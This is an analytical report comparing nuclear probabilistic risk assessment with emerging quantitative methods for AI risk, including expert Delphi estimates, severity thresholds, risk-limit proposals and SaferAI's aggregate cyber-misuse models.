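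*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and can then revise their answers. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

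For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

The count of 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe assumes no new precautions. In that case, AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest average probability, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 17% to 26%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With the pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

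MIT FutureTech's published definitions cover ten kinds of harm, and the experts were told to use the highest level that applied to any of them. An expert could therefore put points on "catastrophic" while expecting a $150 billion loss with no deaths, or a global loss of privacy. We can't tell from the answers which of these the expert had in mind, so the first figure shouldn't be read as a 21.5% chance of a million deaths.

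The ten columns may not match each other either. The study itself suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths, but the scale puts it with more than one million. The money column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but pilot tests showed that this was too low, because some estimates already put the yearly damage from AI above that. The study raised the starting point to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion.

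The count of 18 could also change easily, because the researchers warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. They used that line only as a convenient way to compare risks. They did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe is. Adding the 24 probabilities would not answer that, since many of the catastrophes would probably happen together.

The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. This tendency affects the absolute numbers more than the ranking, but the top five risks are nearly tied anyway, with average severities from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale.

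*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. Any reactor regulator would agree if the catastrophe were a million deaths. The other harms in the top level are harder to compare with reactor limits, because those limits cover specific kinds of death and do not cover privacy or democracy.

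### Deaths or dollars

Several definitions of a very bad outcome, including the one in California's SB 53, require either some number of deaths or some amount of money. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind had not told the external reviewers what it meant by "severe harm", so they looked at New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance and settled on more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

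The Forecasting Research Institute has used two such thresholds. Its panel of experts and superforecasters made forecasts for events with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its automated dashboard uses 100,000 deaths or $220 billion.

Dividing the money by the deaths shows how little these thresholds have in common:

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage divided by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
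| Forecasting Research Institute, dashboard | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| External reviewers, severe harm | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The last column varies by a factor of 20,000. Most of these thresholds are two separate tests, and an event counts if it passes either one. The person who wrote the threshold may have wanted to catch deadly events and expensive events without any view on how many dollars equal a death. The variation therefore doesn't show that the institute's panel values a life 20,000 times as highly as the experts in the Delphi study do.

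The dashboard, by contrast, treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion as equivalent, and Wisakanto and colleagues intend their levels to be equivalent too. This matters when an event causes both kinds of harm. Suppose an attack kills 60,000 people and costs $120 billion. At $2.2 million per death, the money equals about 55,000 more deaths, which brings the total to about 115,000 and over the 100,000 threshold. If deaths and money were tested separately, the attack would reach neither threshold.

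Forecasts for different thresholds are hard to compare for the same reason. An AI-caused accident with 60 deaths and little damage would count for the institute's panel and under SB 53, but it would be far below the catastrophic level in the Delphi study. A $120 billion financial loss with no deaths would count for the panel and the Delphi study but fall short of the dashboard's $220 billion threshold. Two forecasters using different thresholds could therefore give very different probabilities even if they agreed completely about what AI will do.

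SaferAI avoids the problem in its cyber models by measuring harm only in dollars. This works well for fraud and ransomware, where most of the damage is financial and estimates can be checked against yearly loss figures. It works less well for an attack on a hospital, where the cost of restoring the computers could be the least important part of the harm.

### Proposals for limits on AI risk

Analysts can use a severity scale to rate how bad an outcome is, but someone still has to decide what probability of that outcome is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that companies and regulators set limits on risk itself. For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Other industries already have limits like this. In American aviation, failures that would prevent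 a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

One argument for such limits is consistency. A company that sets one capability threshold for biology and another for cyberattacks may be accepting far more risk in one area without realizing it, whereas expected deaths can be compared across both. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit just by estimating the risks. Their better argument is that publishing a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, which it has a strong incentive to do after spending a year building a model.

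"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, rather than rely on the limits alone to decide whether to release a model, because the risk estimates are too unreliable. The company sets a risk limit, models the ways a capability could lead to harm, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The NRC's surrogates relate to its health objectives in a similar way, although the NRC had decades of plant data and several Level 3 studies to help it relate core damage to deaths.

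Anyone who writes an AI limit also has to settle several things that a reactor limit settles almost automatically:

- **Place.** The cancer objective applies within ten miles. People use AI models everywhere, so Koessler and colleagues think a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world.
- **Time.** They suggest a period of 12 months, to fit the business year, but note that a weapon that takes several years to develop would then fall outside it.
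- **Scope.** A limit for one type of accident should be stricter than a limit for all of them together. The US space industry once had three separate limits of 30 in a million for a rocket launch, covering debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total.
- **Baseline.** Cyberattacks happen without AI, so the limit should normally apply to uplift. It should also be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

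The choice of baseline causes the most trouble. If a company compares its new model with a world that already contains its rivals' models, the increase in risk may look tiny. Every company can make the same argument, so the total risk can keep rising while each company stays within its limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that society accepts the risk from all the companies together, while most discussion is about one company's process at a time. Reactor regulators face a similar problem. South Korea applies its limits to each reactor, while the United Kingdom applies its main limits to the whole site. Interest in site-wide limits grew after several reactors failed together at Fukushima in 2011.

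Regulators have mostly copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and many limit each person's risk of death to one in a million per year. Limits for large accidents vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An AI company could therefore cite a precedent for a limit anywhere in that range.

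The alternative is to weigh harms against benefits, as shipping regulators have done. They used company revenue to measure benefit, took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, and applied it to ships. This would be hard to repeat for AI, since revenue would miss much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery.

Official documents have started to call for something of this kind without giving a number. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. The EU's AI Act requires measures that take account of the "severity and probability" of risks. A March 2025 draft of the EU code of practice explicitly called for risk tiers, according to Caputo and colleagues. These are categories of expected harm, each with precautions that the company commits to in advance. *Intolerable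 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers guidance on setting limits, but acknowledges that few people have put AI risk thresholds into practice.

Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where the evidence allows it. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for this, because there is a baseline, companies report many incidents, and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. For damage to fundamental rights or to public information, they would have managers write scenarios and define the tiers by how much of each has come true. This seems more honest than putting a dollar value on voter suppression, although two assessors could easily disagree about how much of a scenario has come true.

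### Objections to numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main objection to their own proposal. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. A strict limit based on unreliable estimates could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. They therefore propose letting the estimates inform decisions for now and relying on them more as they improve. A company could then exceed its limit and still release the model, but they suggest it should at least have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

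A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. With this much uncertainty, a company could reach almost any answer by choosing its assumptions, and the result would look more rigorous than an opinion. Koessler and colleagues propose using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily control the total. Regulators could also check the estimates, but they would need a lot of expertise.

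Others object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to be responsible for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues accept this and would apply the limits only to certain effects. They think the case for limits is strongest where a single event could do great harm and there is no other company between the developer and the user to hold responsible. These limits would not cover job losses, however large.

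In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) think the difficulty starts before anyone estimates a probability, because people must first decide, for social purposes, what a risk analysis will cover. They call risk analysis political for this reason. A chemical store might explode, contaminate groundwater, slowly poison its neighbors or set off failures in the buildings around it. These dangers are real whether or not anyone studies them, but someone has to choose which ones to assess, and an analyst can assign probabilities only to those. Troxell and colleagues also worry that risk assessment favors industry, because a long analysis can leave a danger in place while critics have to prove that the risk is unacceptable.

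The NRC's health objectives count cancers but leave out lost homes, a choice that no fact about radiation required. But Koessler and colleagues seem right to argue that a company also chooses how much harm to accept, and of which kinds, when it releases a model with no stated limit. If the company puts a limit in writing, people outside it can see what the limit covers and argue about it.

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. In AI, companies have mostly done both. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. How an analyst reports the results affects how much is left for regulators to decide. A regulator can set a limit for each harm if deaths, displacement and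 costs are reported separately, but an analyst who merges them into one severity level has already decided how to weigh them against each other.

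## Sorting scenarios into bins

A reactor PRA can contain thousands of accident sequences, too many to put each one through the consequence calculation. For 5,000 sequences, an analyst would have to simulate a melting core for each one, then follow almost 44 million plumes to cover all 8,760 hours of a year's weather. Analysts instead sort the sequences into bins and do these calculations once per bin.

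People who model AI risk also have far more scenarios than they can analyze. So far they have mostly analyzed a few and dropped the rest, which affects the estimate of total harm differently from grouping the scenarios.

### From accident sequences to a representative release

Reactor analysts group accidents twice before Level 3. They first assign each accident sequence to a plant damage state, which the NRC defines as the configuration of the plant and its systems at the onset of core damage. They typically ask whether the cooling system is still under high pressure, whether any electric power is left, whether the containment sprays work and whether the containment is sealed. If an accident that began with a failed pump and one that began with a fire in a cable room have the same answers, analysts treat them as one accident from then on. The frequency of a plant damage state is the sum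 of the frequencies of its sequences.

Another event tree starts from each plant damage state and covers what the melting core might do to the containment. For NUREG-1150, the NRC relied on expert judgment for some of the probabilities in these trees. The trees have many endpoints, so analysts group them into release categories by how and when the containment fails and roughly how much radioactive material escapes. They then use the source term of one simulated accident to represent the whole category. EDF Energy followed these steps in this order for the British version of the EPR, a large modern reactor. The company started from a study of the American version but had to change the model to fit design differences, so even closely related reactors may need their own analysis.

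A draft guide to Level 2 analysis from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, lists the amount, timing, energy, duration and location of a release, along with the material's physical and chemical form. The list can be this short because only what leaves the plant can harm people downwind. Once an analyst knows the release, its cause, such as which valve stuck, usually doesn't matter. Earthquakes are an exception because they can also damage the roads people need to escape.

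Analysts also group similar hours of weather into bins, and each hour they sample represents a share of its bin. If 440 hours of the year fall into one rainy bin and the analyst samples 10 of them, each represents 44 hours and gets a weight of 44/8,760, or about 0.5%. The NRC listed four sampling methods for CRAC2, a forerunner of MACCS. One of them, importance sampling, takes more of the hours that matter most and lowers their weights to compensate.

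The edges of these bins are partly arbitrary. In one method that Sandia National Laboratories presented with a MACCS study, a very sunny hour falls in the most turbulent class if the wind is 2.9 meters per second and in the next class if it is 3.1. Using the weights also means assuming that the time of the accident is unrelated to the weather, which is reasonable when a pump breaks but less so when a storm cuts the plant's power.

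### What makes a good bin

In the risk sum, R = Σ fₖ × Cₖ, the frequency *fₖ* is the total for all sequences in bin *k*, but the consequence *Cₖ* comes from a single case. The sequences in a bin should therefore have similar consequences. Each sequence should also be in only one bin, so that its frequency isn't counted twice. Event trees largely prevent this double counting, since an accident can take only one branch at each fork.

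The representative case also shouldn't be much less severe than another sequence in the bin. Suppose a bin contains ten sequences, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. Nine of them would kill 100 people and the tenth would kill 10,000, so the expected number of deaths is 0.00109 per year. Using one of the nine milder sequences to represent the bin gives 0.0001, which is about 11 times too low. Using the worst sequence gives 0.01, about 9 times too high. Using the average of 1,090 deaths gives the right expected value, but the exceedance curve then shows no accident with more than 1,090 deaths. The best solution is to give the tenth sequence its own bin.

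These choices are easy to get wrong, and the IAEA's draft guide recommends that independent reviewers assess the grouping of both plant damage states and release categories. The reactor industry has also taken a long time to standardize this work. ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2024), from two American engineering societies, replaced a ten-year-old trial version.

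### How the NRC arrived at eight categories

The number of bins grows quickly with the number of reactors. If one reactor has ten release categories, two identical reactors have 55 possible combinations and three have 220. Cooper and colleagues cite this growth as their reason for keeping only three of the more important reactor categories in their earthquake study: a containment that never seals, one that fails late and one that fails after a gas burn.

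Three categories still allow six pairs, but the published results include only two. Those two pairs, two states of pool damage, and two stages of the refueling cycle make eight combinations.

An analyst can use their consequence figures to check the bins. The stage of the refueling cycle matters, because it accounts for the fourfold difference in the dose from the pools. The two states of pool damage have identical consequences throughout, so someone who only wanted the total could merge them and get the same answer from four categories. Releases in the two reactor pairs start at very different times, but the cancer risk from the reactors differs by only 6%.

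The study sorts earthquakes into eight sizes, and Cooper and colleagues analyzed only size 6. They had first looked for links between accidents at different parts of the site, and found that earthquakes were the only important events that could start accidents in both the reactors and the pools. Earthquakes also account for more than half of the frequency of core damage in both reactors together. Sizes 3 to 6 contribute most to that frequency, while sizes 5 to 7 matter most for the pools.

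Size 6 was the only earthquake size at which two urgent jobs would need the same portable pump, water supplies and people. Operators would have about 10 hours to get water to the pools and about 22 hours to set up containment sprays. After a smaller earthquake, the pools would not need emergency water for many days. After a larger one, water would slosh out of the pools so violently that radiation would immediately make the floor above them uninhabitable, so the analysts assumed that nobody could help.

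Cooper and colleagues describe size 6 as a potential "worst case". It is the worst case for people who have to share equipment, although sizes 7 and 8 would do more damage. Size 6 therefore suits a study of how the reactors and pools affect each other, but it is a poor basis for estimating the risk of the whole site. Cooper and colleagues did not calculate a total for the site, and thought that doing so would have provided no new insights. They say that they had limited time and resources, and they call the result a proof of concept.

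The selection still affects how people read the result. In its public notice, the NRC called the risk from this scenario low compared with the other results. The eight categories account for 1.3% of the frequency of all the modeled size 6 earthquake accidents that damage both reactors, but about 6% of the economic cost. These shares are small partly because the pools often survive and partly because the team left out other combinations. The published totals don't show how much each reason contributes.

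### What pruning does to the total

SaferAI had to make similar choices for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe each possible attack by its actor, target and "vector", or type of attack. They took all three lists from existing sources so that others could repeat the exercise. The actors come from the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the most capable nation-states. The targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, and the types of attack come from a study of real incidents. Crossing the lists gives 560 combinations, which is consistent with five levels of actor, 16 sectors and seven types of attack.

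They cut this number by preferring attacks that have been common in the past, removing unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target, and keeping those in which AI is likely to help the attacker. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the team also removed near-duplicates and worked through the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. They ended up with nine scenarios:

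| Actor level | Scenarios | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Phishing | Financially attractive or data-rich organizations |
| 2 | Data breach; breaking in to sell access | Financially attractive or data-rich organizations |
| 3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Financially attractive or data-rich organizations |
| 4 | Disruption of a small facility; disruption of a large facility | Critical infrastructure |
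| 5 (leading nation-states) | Espionage | Government, defense and communications |

Nine is less than 2% of 560, but the models may cover more than 2% of the harm, because the nine may include most of the common attacks and the team also regrouped the targets and attack types. Nobody knows the actual share. When reactor analysts put two sequences in one bin, they add the frequencies together. Deleting a combination instead removes its frequency from the total, so even deleting a near-duplicate makes the total too low unless the modeler adds its frequency to the scenario that remains.

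Murray and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say that comparing their models with a limit on total risk would first require working out how each modeled scenario relates to the broader category it represents. In a reactor PRA, the summed frequency of a release category already provides that link. SaferAI's list also has an obvious gap, because none of the nine scenarios covers transportation and emergency services, a fourth group of targets that the team defined.

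Double counting is also possible. A criminal who breaks in and sells access may sell it to the person who then steals the data, so anyone adding up the nine results would have to check that the same loss wasn't counted under both scenarios.

Pruning scenarios by history is particularly awkward for AI because a main concern is that AI will let people carry out attacks they couldn't before. The table gives each level of actor only one kind of target. This fits what those actors have done so far, but it leaves out an amateur who uses AI to attack a power station. The team did include small and large versions of two attacks to see whether AI helps people move up to harder targets. But if nobody currently attempts an attack, its baseline risk is zero, so the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it is undefined. Murray and colleagues say that choosing realistic absolute numbers for such a case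 is a different kind of modeling problem. Attacks that nobody has thought of would need yet another approach.

Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favors historically common scenarios, but reasonably argue that this may be justified over the next 12 months, when novel scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the risk. They also included a few novel features for variety. Their argument seems right for ordinary criminal losses, since most fraud next year will resemble fraud this year.

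The argument is weaker for rare, very damaging attacks, where a single new method could matter more than all the familiar ones. SaferAI published the method in December 2025, so the 12 months have nearly passed, and anyone using the nine models now should redo the selection first.

SaferAI also departed from reactor practice by asking experts for estimates that cover a whole class of targets. A reactor analysis uses one source term to represent each release category. Murray and colleagues considered similarly modeling one typical computer network to represent all similar targets, but decided against it because AI may help attackers to different degrees on different networks, and because there is little data on any specific setup. Their approach avoids choosing an unrepresentative network, but experts must average across targets in their heads, so nobody can check whether they gave the worst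 targets enough weight.

### What overlap does to the total

Wisakanto and colleagues worry more about missing a danger than about counting it twice. Their "PRA for AI" framework sorts hazards under four broad headings:

- **Capabilities** are what the AI system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about a risky subject, such as biology.
- **Affordances** are the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
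- **Impact domains** are where the harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere.

Each heading divides into groups, groups into aspects, aspects into clusters of hazards, and clusters into single hazards. The lowest layers contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. They imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible.

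The categories overlap on purpose. An attack might need strong reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. An assessor could find it under capabilities, domain knowledge or affordances, and again under the part of society it harms. If the attack had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, adding up all four entries would give 4 in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues accept the overlap because real AI risks are interconnected and often don't fit strict boundaries. They think it improves coverage and makes interactions easier to study.

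The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues converts each scenario's severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. It reports the highest level in each group rather than adding the levels, so entering the same scenario four times does not inflate the result. They chose the maximum so that milder scenarios would not dilute the worst ones. Assessors can also give one scenario several combinations of severity and likelihood, which helps keep a rare but terrible version of it visible.

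The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how many separate dangers there are. If ten unrelated scenarios each have a 1 in 50 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. That would put the group in the workbook's top likelihood band, which starts at 1 in 10, although none of the ten scenarios belongs there. The workbook also produces a grid that counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, but duplicates inflate these counts, so a reader can't tell ten dangers from one danger that assessors found ten times.

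Murray and colleagues describe the framework's choice of scenarios as systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues offer shorter and longer versions of the assessment for this reason, and advise against going through every combination of three or more aspects. They defend breadth by arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good argument for breadth in a search for dangers, but it is less convincing for an estimate of total harm, which needs categories that can be added together.

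### Why AI has no source term

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks by their general features instead. There are seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintentional harm |
| Competency | An AI that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AIs or both as the source |
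| Polarity | One agent or several interacting |
| Linearity | A direct causal path or one with feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders |
| Order | A direct effect or a knock-on effect |

Chin applies the seven dimensions, whose options give 192 possible combinations, to six risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons match cyberattacks on every dimension except whether humans have to be the source. Chin also notes that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian state has similar dimensions to these weapons but a very different pathway. A bin that held both would combine mass deaths with a loss of freedom, and no single case could represent them.

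Assigning the labels takes judgment too. Chin describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as variable in the discussion, but as competent and first-order in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and the list of six risks is incomplete, and doesn't try to estimate probabilities or severities. The purpose is to find precautions that work for many risks at once, such as checking customers' identities, which could help against several kinds of deliberate misuse. Risks that call for the same precaution can reasonably share a category even if their consequences differ, but such a category can't be used to supply the *Cₖ* in a risk sum.

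Analysts can sort reactor accidents by source term because every release consists of radioactive material, which they can describe in the same few physical quantities whatever caused the accident. AI can contribute to harm through stolen data, a disabled power grid, dangerous advice or a bad medical decision, and these have no common unit before they harm people. A benchmark score comes too early in the chain of events to sort these scenarios because it describes only the hazard. Sorting them by deaths or dollars would require analysts to know the consequences before choosing a bin.

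Wisakanto and colleagues come closest with the hazards at the end of their risk pathways, such as an intruder gaining control of a power grid. These hazards occupy roughly the same place as a release in a reactor PRA, just before the harm to the public. But the framework has no standard set of measurements for them like the IAEA's list for a release, so a ten-minute grid failure and a three-week one could share a label.

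Bins are also harder to weight when attackers can choose the conditions. Analysts can calculate the weights of weather bins from past records because a radioactive plume is just as likely to meet rain whether or not the town downwind is prepared. But someone attacking a hospital can wait for a holiday weekend or choose a hospital with weaker defenses. If they do, weights based on how often each condition occurred in the past would understate how often attacks happen under the worst conditions.

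## Modeling the path from an AI failure to harm

MACCS estimates the harm from a reactor release by calculating where the plume goes, how much radiation people receive and how many of them get away in time. Models of harm from AI need substitutes for those calculations. SaferAI uses a chain of steps that an attacker has to complete and assigns a probability to each. The "PRA for AI" framework by Wisakanto and colleagues describes how harm spreads from an AI system into society but leaves most of the numbers to the assessor's judgment.

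SaferAI's cyber models have a rough counterpart for most stages of the reactor calculation:

| Stage | Reactor | SaferAI's cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A release, with a frequency | Attempted attacks: the number of attackers times the attempts each makes per year |
| Transport | A plume carries material downwind | The attacker works through a series of steps |
| Exposure | A dose for the people in each cell of a map | No separate calculation, since each scenario has one class of target |
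| Protection | Evacuation, sheltering and relocation | Defenses, which stay as they were before AI |
| Harm | Deaths, cancers and costs | Dollars per successful attack |

### A chain of steps instead of a plume

Each of SaferAI's models multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The cyber report by Murray and colleagues works this out for ransomware attacks on small firms in a world without AI. It assumes 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and damage of about $0.8 million per success:

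10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

That is about 128 successful attacks. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, at $650,000 per attack. Ransom payments average $165,000 per attack, because about 70% of victims pay nothing.

The number of attacks has two factors because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones make more attempts. These changes might call for different responses, and a single factor would not distinguish them.

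The probability of success takes the most work. Murray and colleagues start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do under 14 objectives, and keep the objectives whose failure would end the attack. An attacker has to achieve all of them, so the overall probability is a product in which each term assumes that the previous step succeeded:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

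In the ransomware example, two preparatory steps always succeed, and the best estimates for the other nine run from 50% to 90%. Only about 1 in 16 attempts gets through all eleven. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, small changes in each can have a large combined effect. If each of the nine rose by a twentieth of its value, the overall probability would rise by 55%.

An attacker can complete some steps by any of several methods. If the attacker can try two independent methods, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so two methods that each work half the time give a 75% chance of success. The models use a separate rule when trying one method rules out the others.

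Each step in SaferAI's chain either succeeds or fails, which is a stronger simplification than any in the plume model. A plume that loses half its material to rain still carries the other half to people downwind. But an attack that fails at the last step of the chain is counted as causing no harm, although a real victim would still have to pay for the cleanup.

Some harm also happens after the chain ends. When a criminal breaks in only to sell the access, most of the damage comes when a buyer uses it. Murray and colleagues modeled the seller in detail but only approximated the buyer's actions, and they suggest linking models in future work.

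The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added. They do not multiply by the probability of getting past the safeguards, because determined attackers could get past most safeguards at the time. This is like assuming in a reactor analysis that the containment always fails. As they stand, the models are therefore unsuitable for judging how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk.

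### The baseline and what AI adds

To measure uplift, SaferAI first needs a baseline, which here means the yearly harm if attackers made no significant use of AI.

The data for this are thin because attackers say little about their work and mostly publicize their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues combined police and government figures, security companies' surveys and case studies, mostly from a period before attackers widely used AI. Anyone who updates the baseline now will have to use older data or estimate what recent losses would have been without AI.

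The researchers checked the ransomware baseline in two ways. First, it implies that each member of a criminal group brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they consider plausible. Second, scaling the ransom income up to everyone in this line of work gives about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This comparison gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is recovery costs, which neither check covers.

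In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a small experiment to test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities that they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one expert and three altered numbers.

The risk model estimates uplift from benchmarks that measure what an AI model can do. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. For each factor, experts estimate the value it would have if a given task were the hardest one the attacker's AI could solve. The AI's benchmark score then determines which value the risk model uses for each factor, and the risk model calculates a yearly loss from those values.

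The result compares a world with AI to a world without it, so it doesn't show what one company's new model would add.

Benchmarks often match the factors poorly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with the skills either one tests. They had to assume that skill at the benchmark tasks is still some indication of both.

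### What the cyber models found

SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025 for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level represented the best systems of the time, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The "saturated" level represented a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. A language model simulating several experts supplied the estimates for all nine scenarios, and human experts also supplied estimates for one of them.

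In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the 2025 level increased the expected yearly harm. Saturating the benchmarks generally increased it further. The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small firms, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentiles in parentheses:

| | State of the art, 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
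| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Harm per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The baseline harm figure is a simple product of best estimates, while the table gives the most likely values of very lopsided simulated distributions. AI's effect therefore can't be judged by comparing the table's $103 million in harm and 1.6% success rate with the baseline's $102 million and 6.4%. The table's two columns can be compared because they use the same method. Between them, the most likely yearly harm nearly doubles, and the success rate rises more than the number of attackers or attempts.

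The human experts estimated much larger increases for this scenario, sometimes more than ten times larger. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low, though nobody has checked them in this way.

Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among its causes, to calculate how much each factor contributed to the change. When the factors are multiplied together, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, harm would rise eightfold. The success rate would account for two thirds of the increase, because quadrupling is the same as doubling twice.

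The factor that mattered most, out of the four, varied across the nine scenarios, and the top factor in one scenario could hardly matter in another. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. The simulated experts' explanation was that extra attempts require more infrastructure and increase the chance of getting caught. The results also show no clear link between an attacker's skill and how much AI helps.

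Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase at the 2025 level. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about victims. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks measure that ability least well, so the largest increase depends heavily on the language model's prior assumptions about phishing.

Expected harm fell below the baseline for espionage by leading nation-states and for ransomware against large firms. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI made these attackers less dangerous.

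It is unclear from the scenarios with small and large targets whether AI helps attackers move up to harder targets. In the ransomware models, more attackers go after small firms, but the number going after large firms changes little. In the infrastructure models, saturating the benchmarks increases the number of attackers targeting large facilities, but successful attacks increase less on large facilities than on small ones. Murray and colleagues conclude that this question needs more direct modeling.

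They describe all of these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results are also more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the saturated case may now be a better guide than the one labeled "state of the art". Checking how current models score on both benchmarks would help a reader judge whether to use either case.

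### Describing how harm spreads

The path in "PRA for AI" starts earlier and ends later than SaferAI's. Wisakanto and colleagues begin with a property of the AI system, such as its reasoning ability or its internet access, and identify a hazard that the property creates. Intermediate steps lead from there to a final hazard, such as the failure of a power grid, and then to the people, institutions or ecosystems that suffer the harm. Assessors can trace the path forward from the property or backward from the harm, and doing both helps them find paths they would miss by doing only one.

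"Propagation operators" describe how the harm changes between steps, which makes them the nearest equivalent to plume transport. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes biased medical diagnoses. The bias distorts individual decisions (skew), and small harms add up as more patients pass through the system (accrual). If other hospitals adopt similar models, they make the same mistakes at the same time (correlation). Other operators include compounding and deliberate exploitation by an adversary.

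A plume model has an equation for how concentration falls with distance. The operators have no such equation, and assessors can treat them in three ways:

- **Quantitatively**, with a validated model such as a simulation of a network or an economy. This is often difficult because the effects on society are so far removed from the AI system.
- **Semi-quantitatively**, with structured expert judgment based on historical comparisons and other evidence. This is the most common approach for the steps that involve society.
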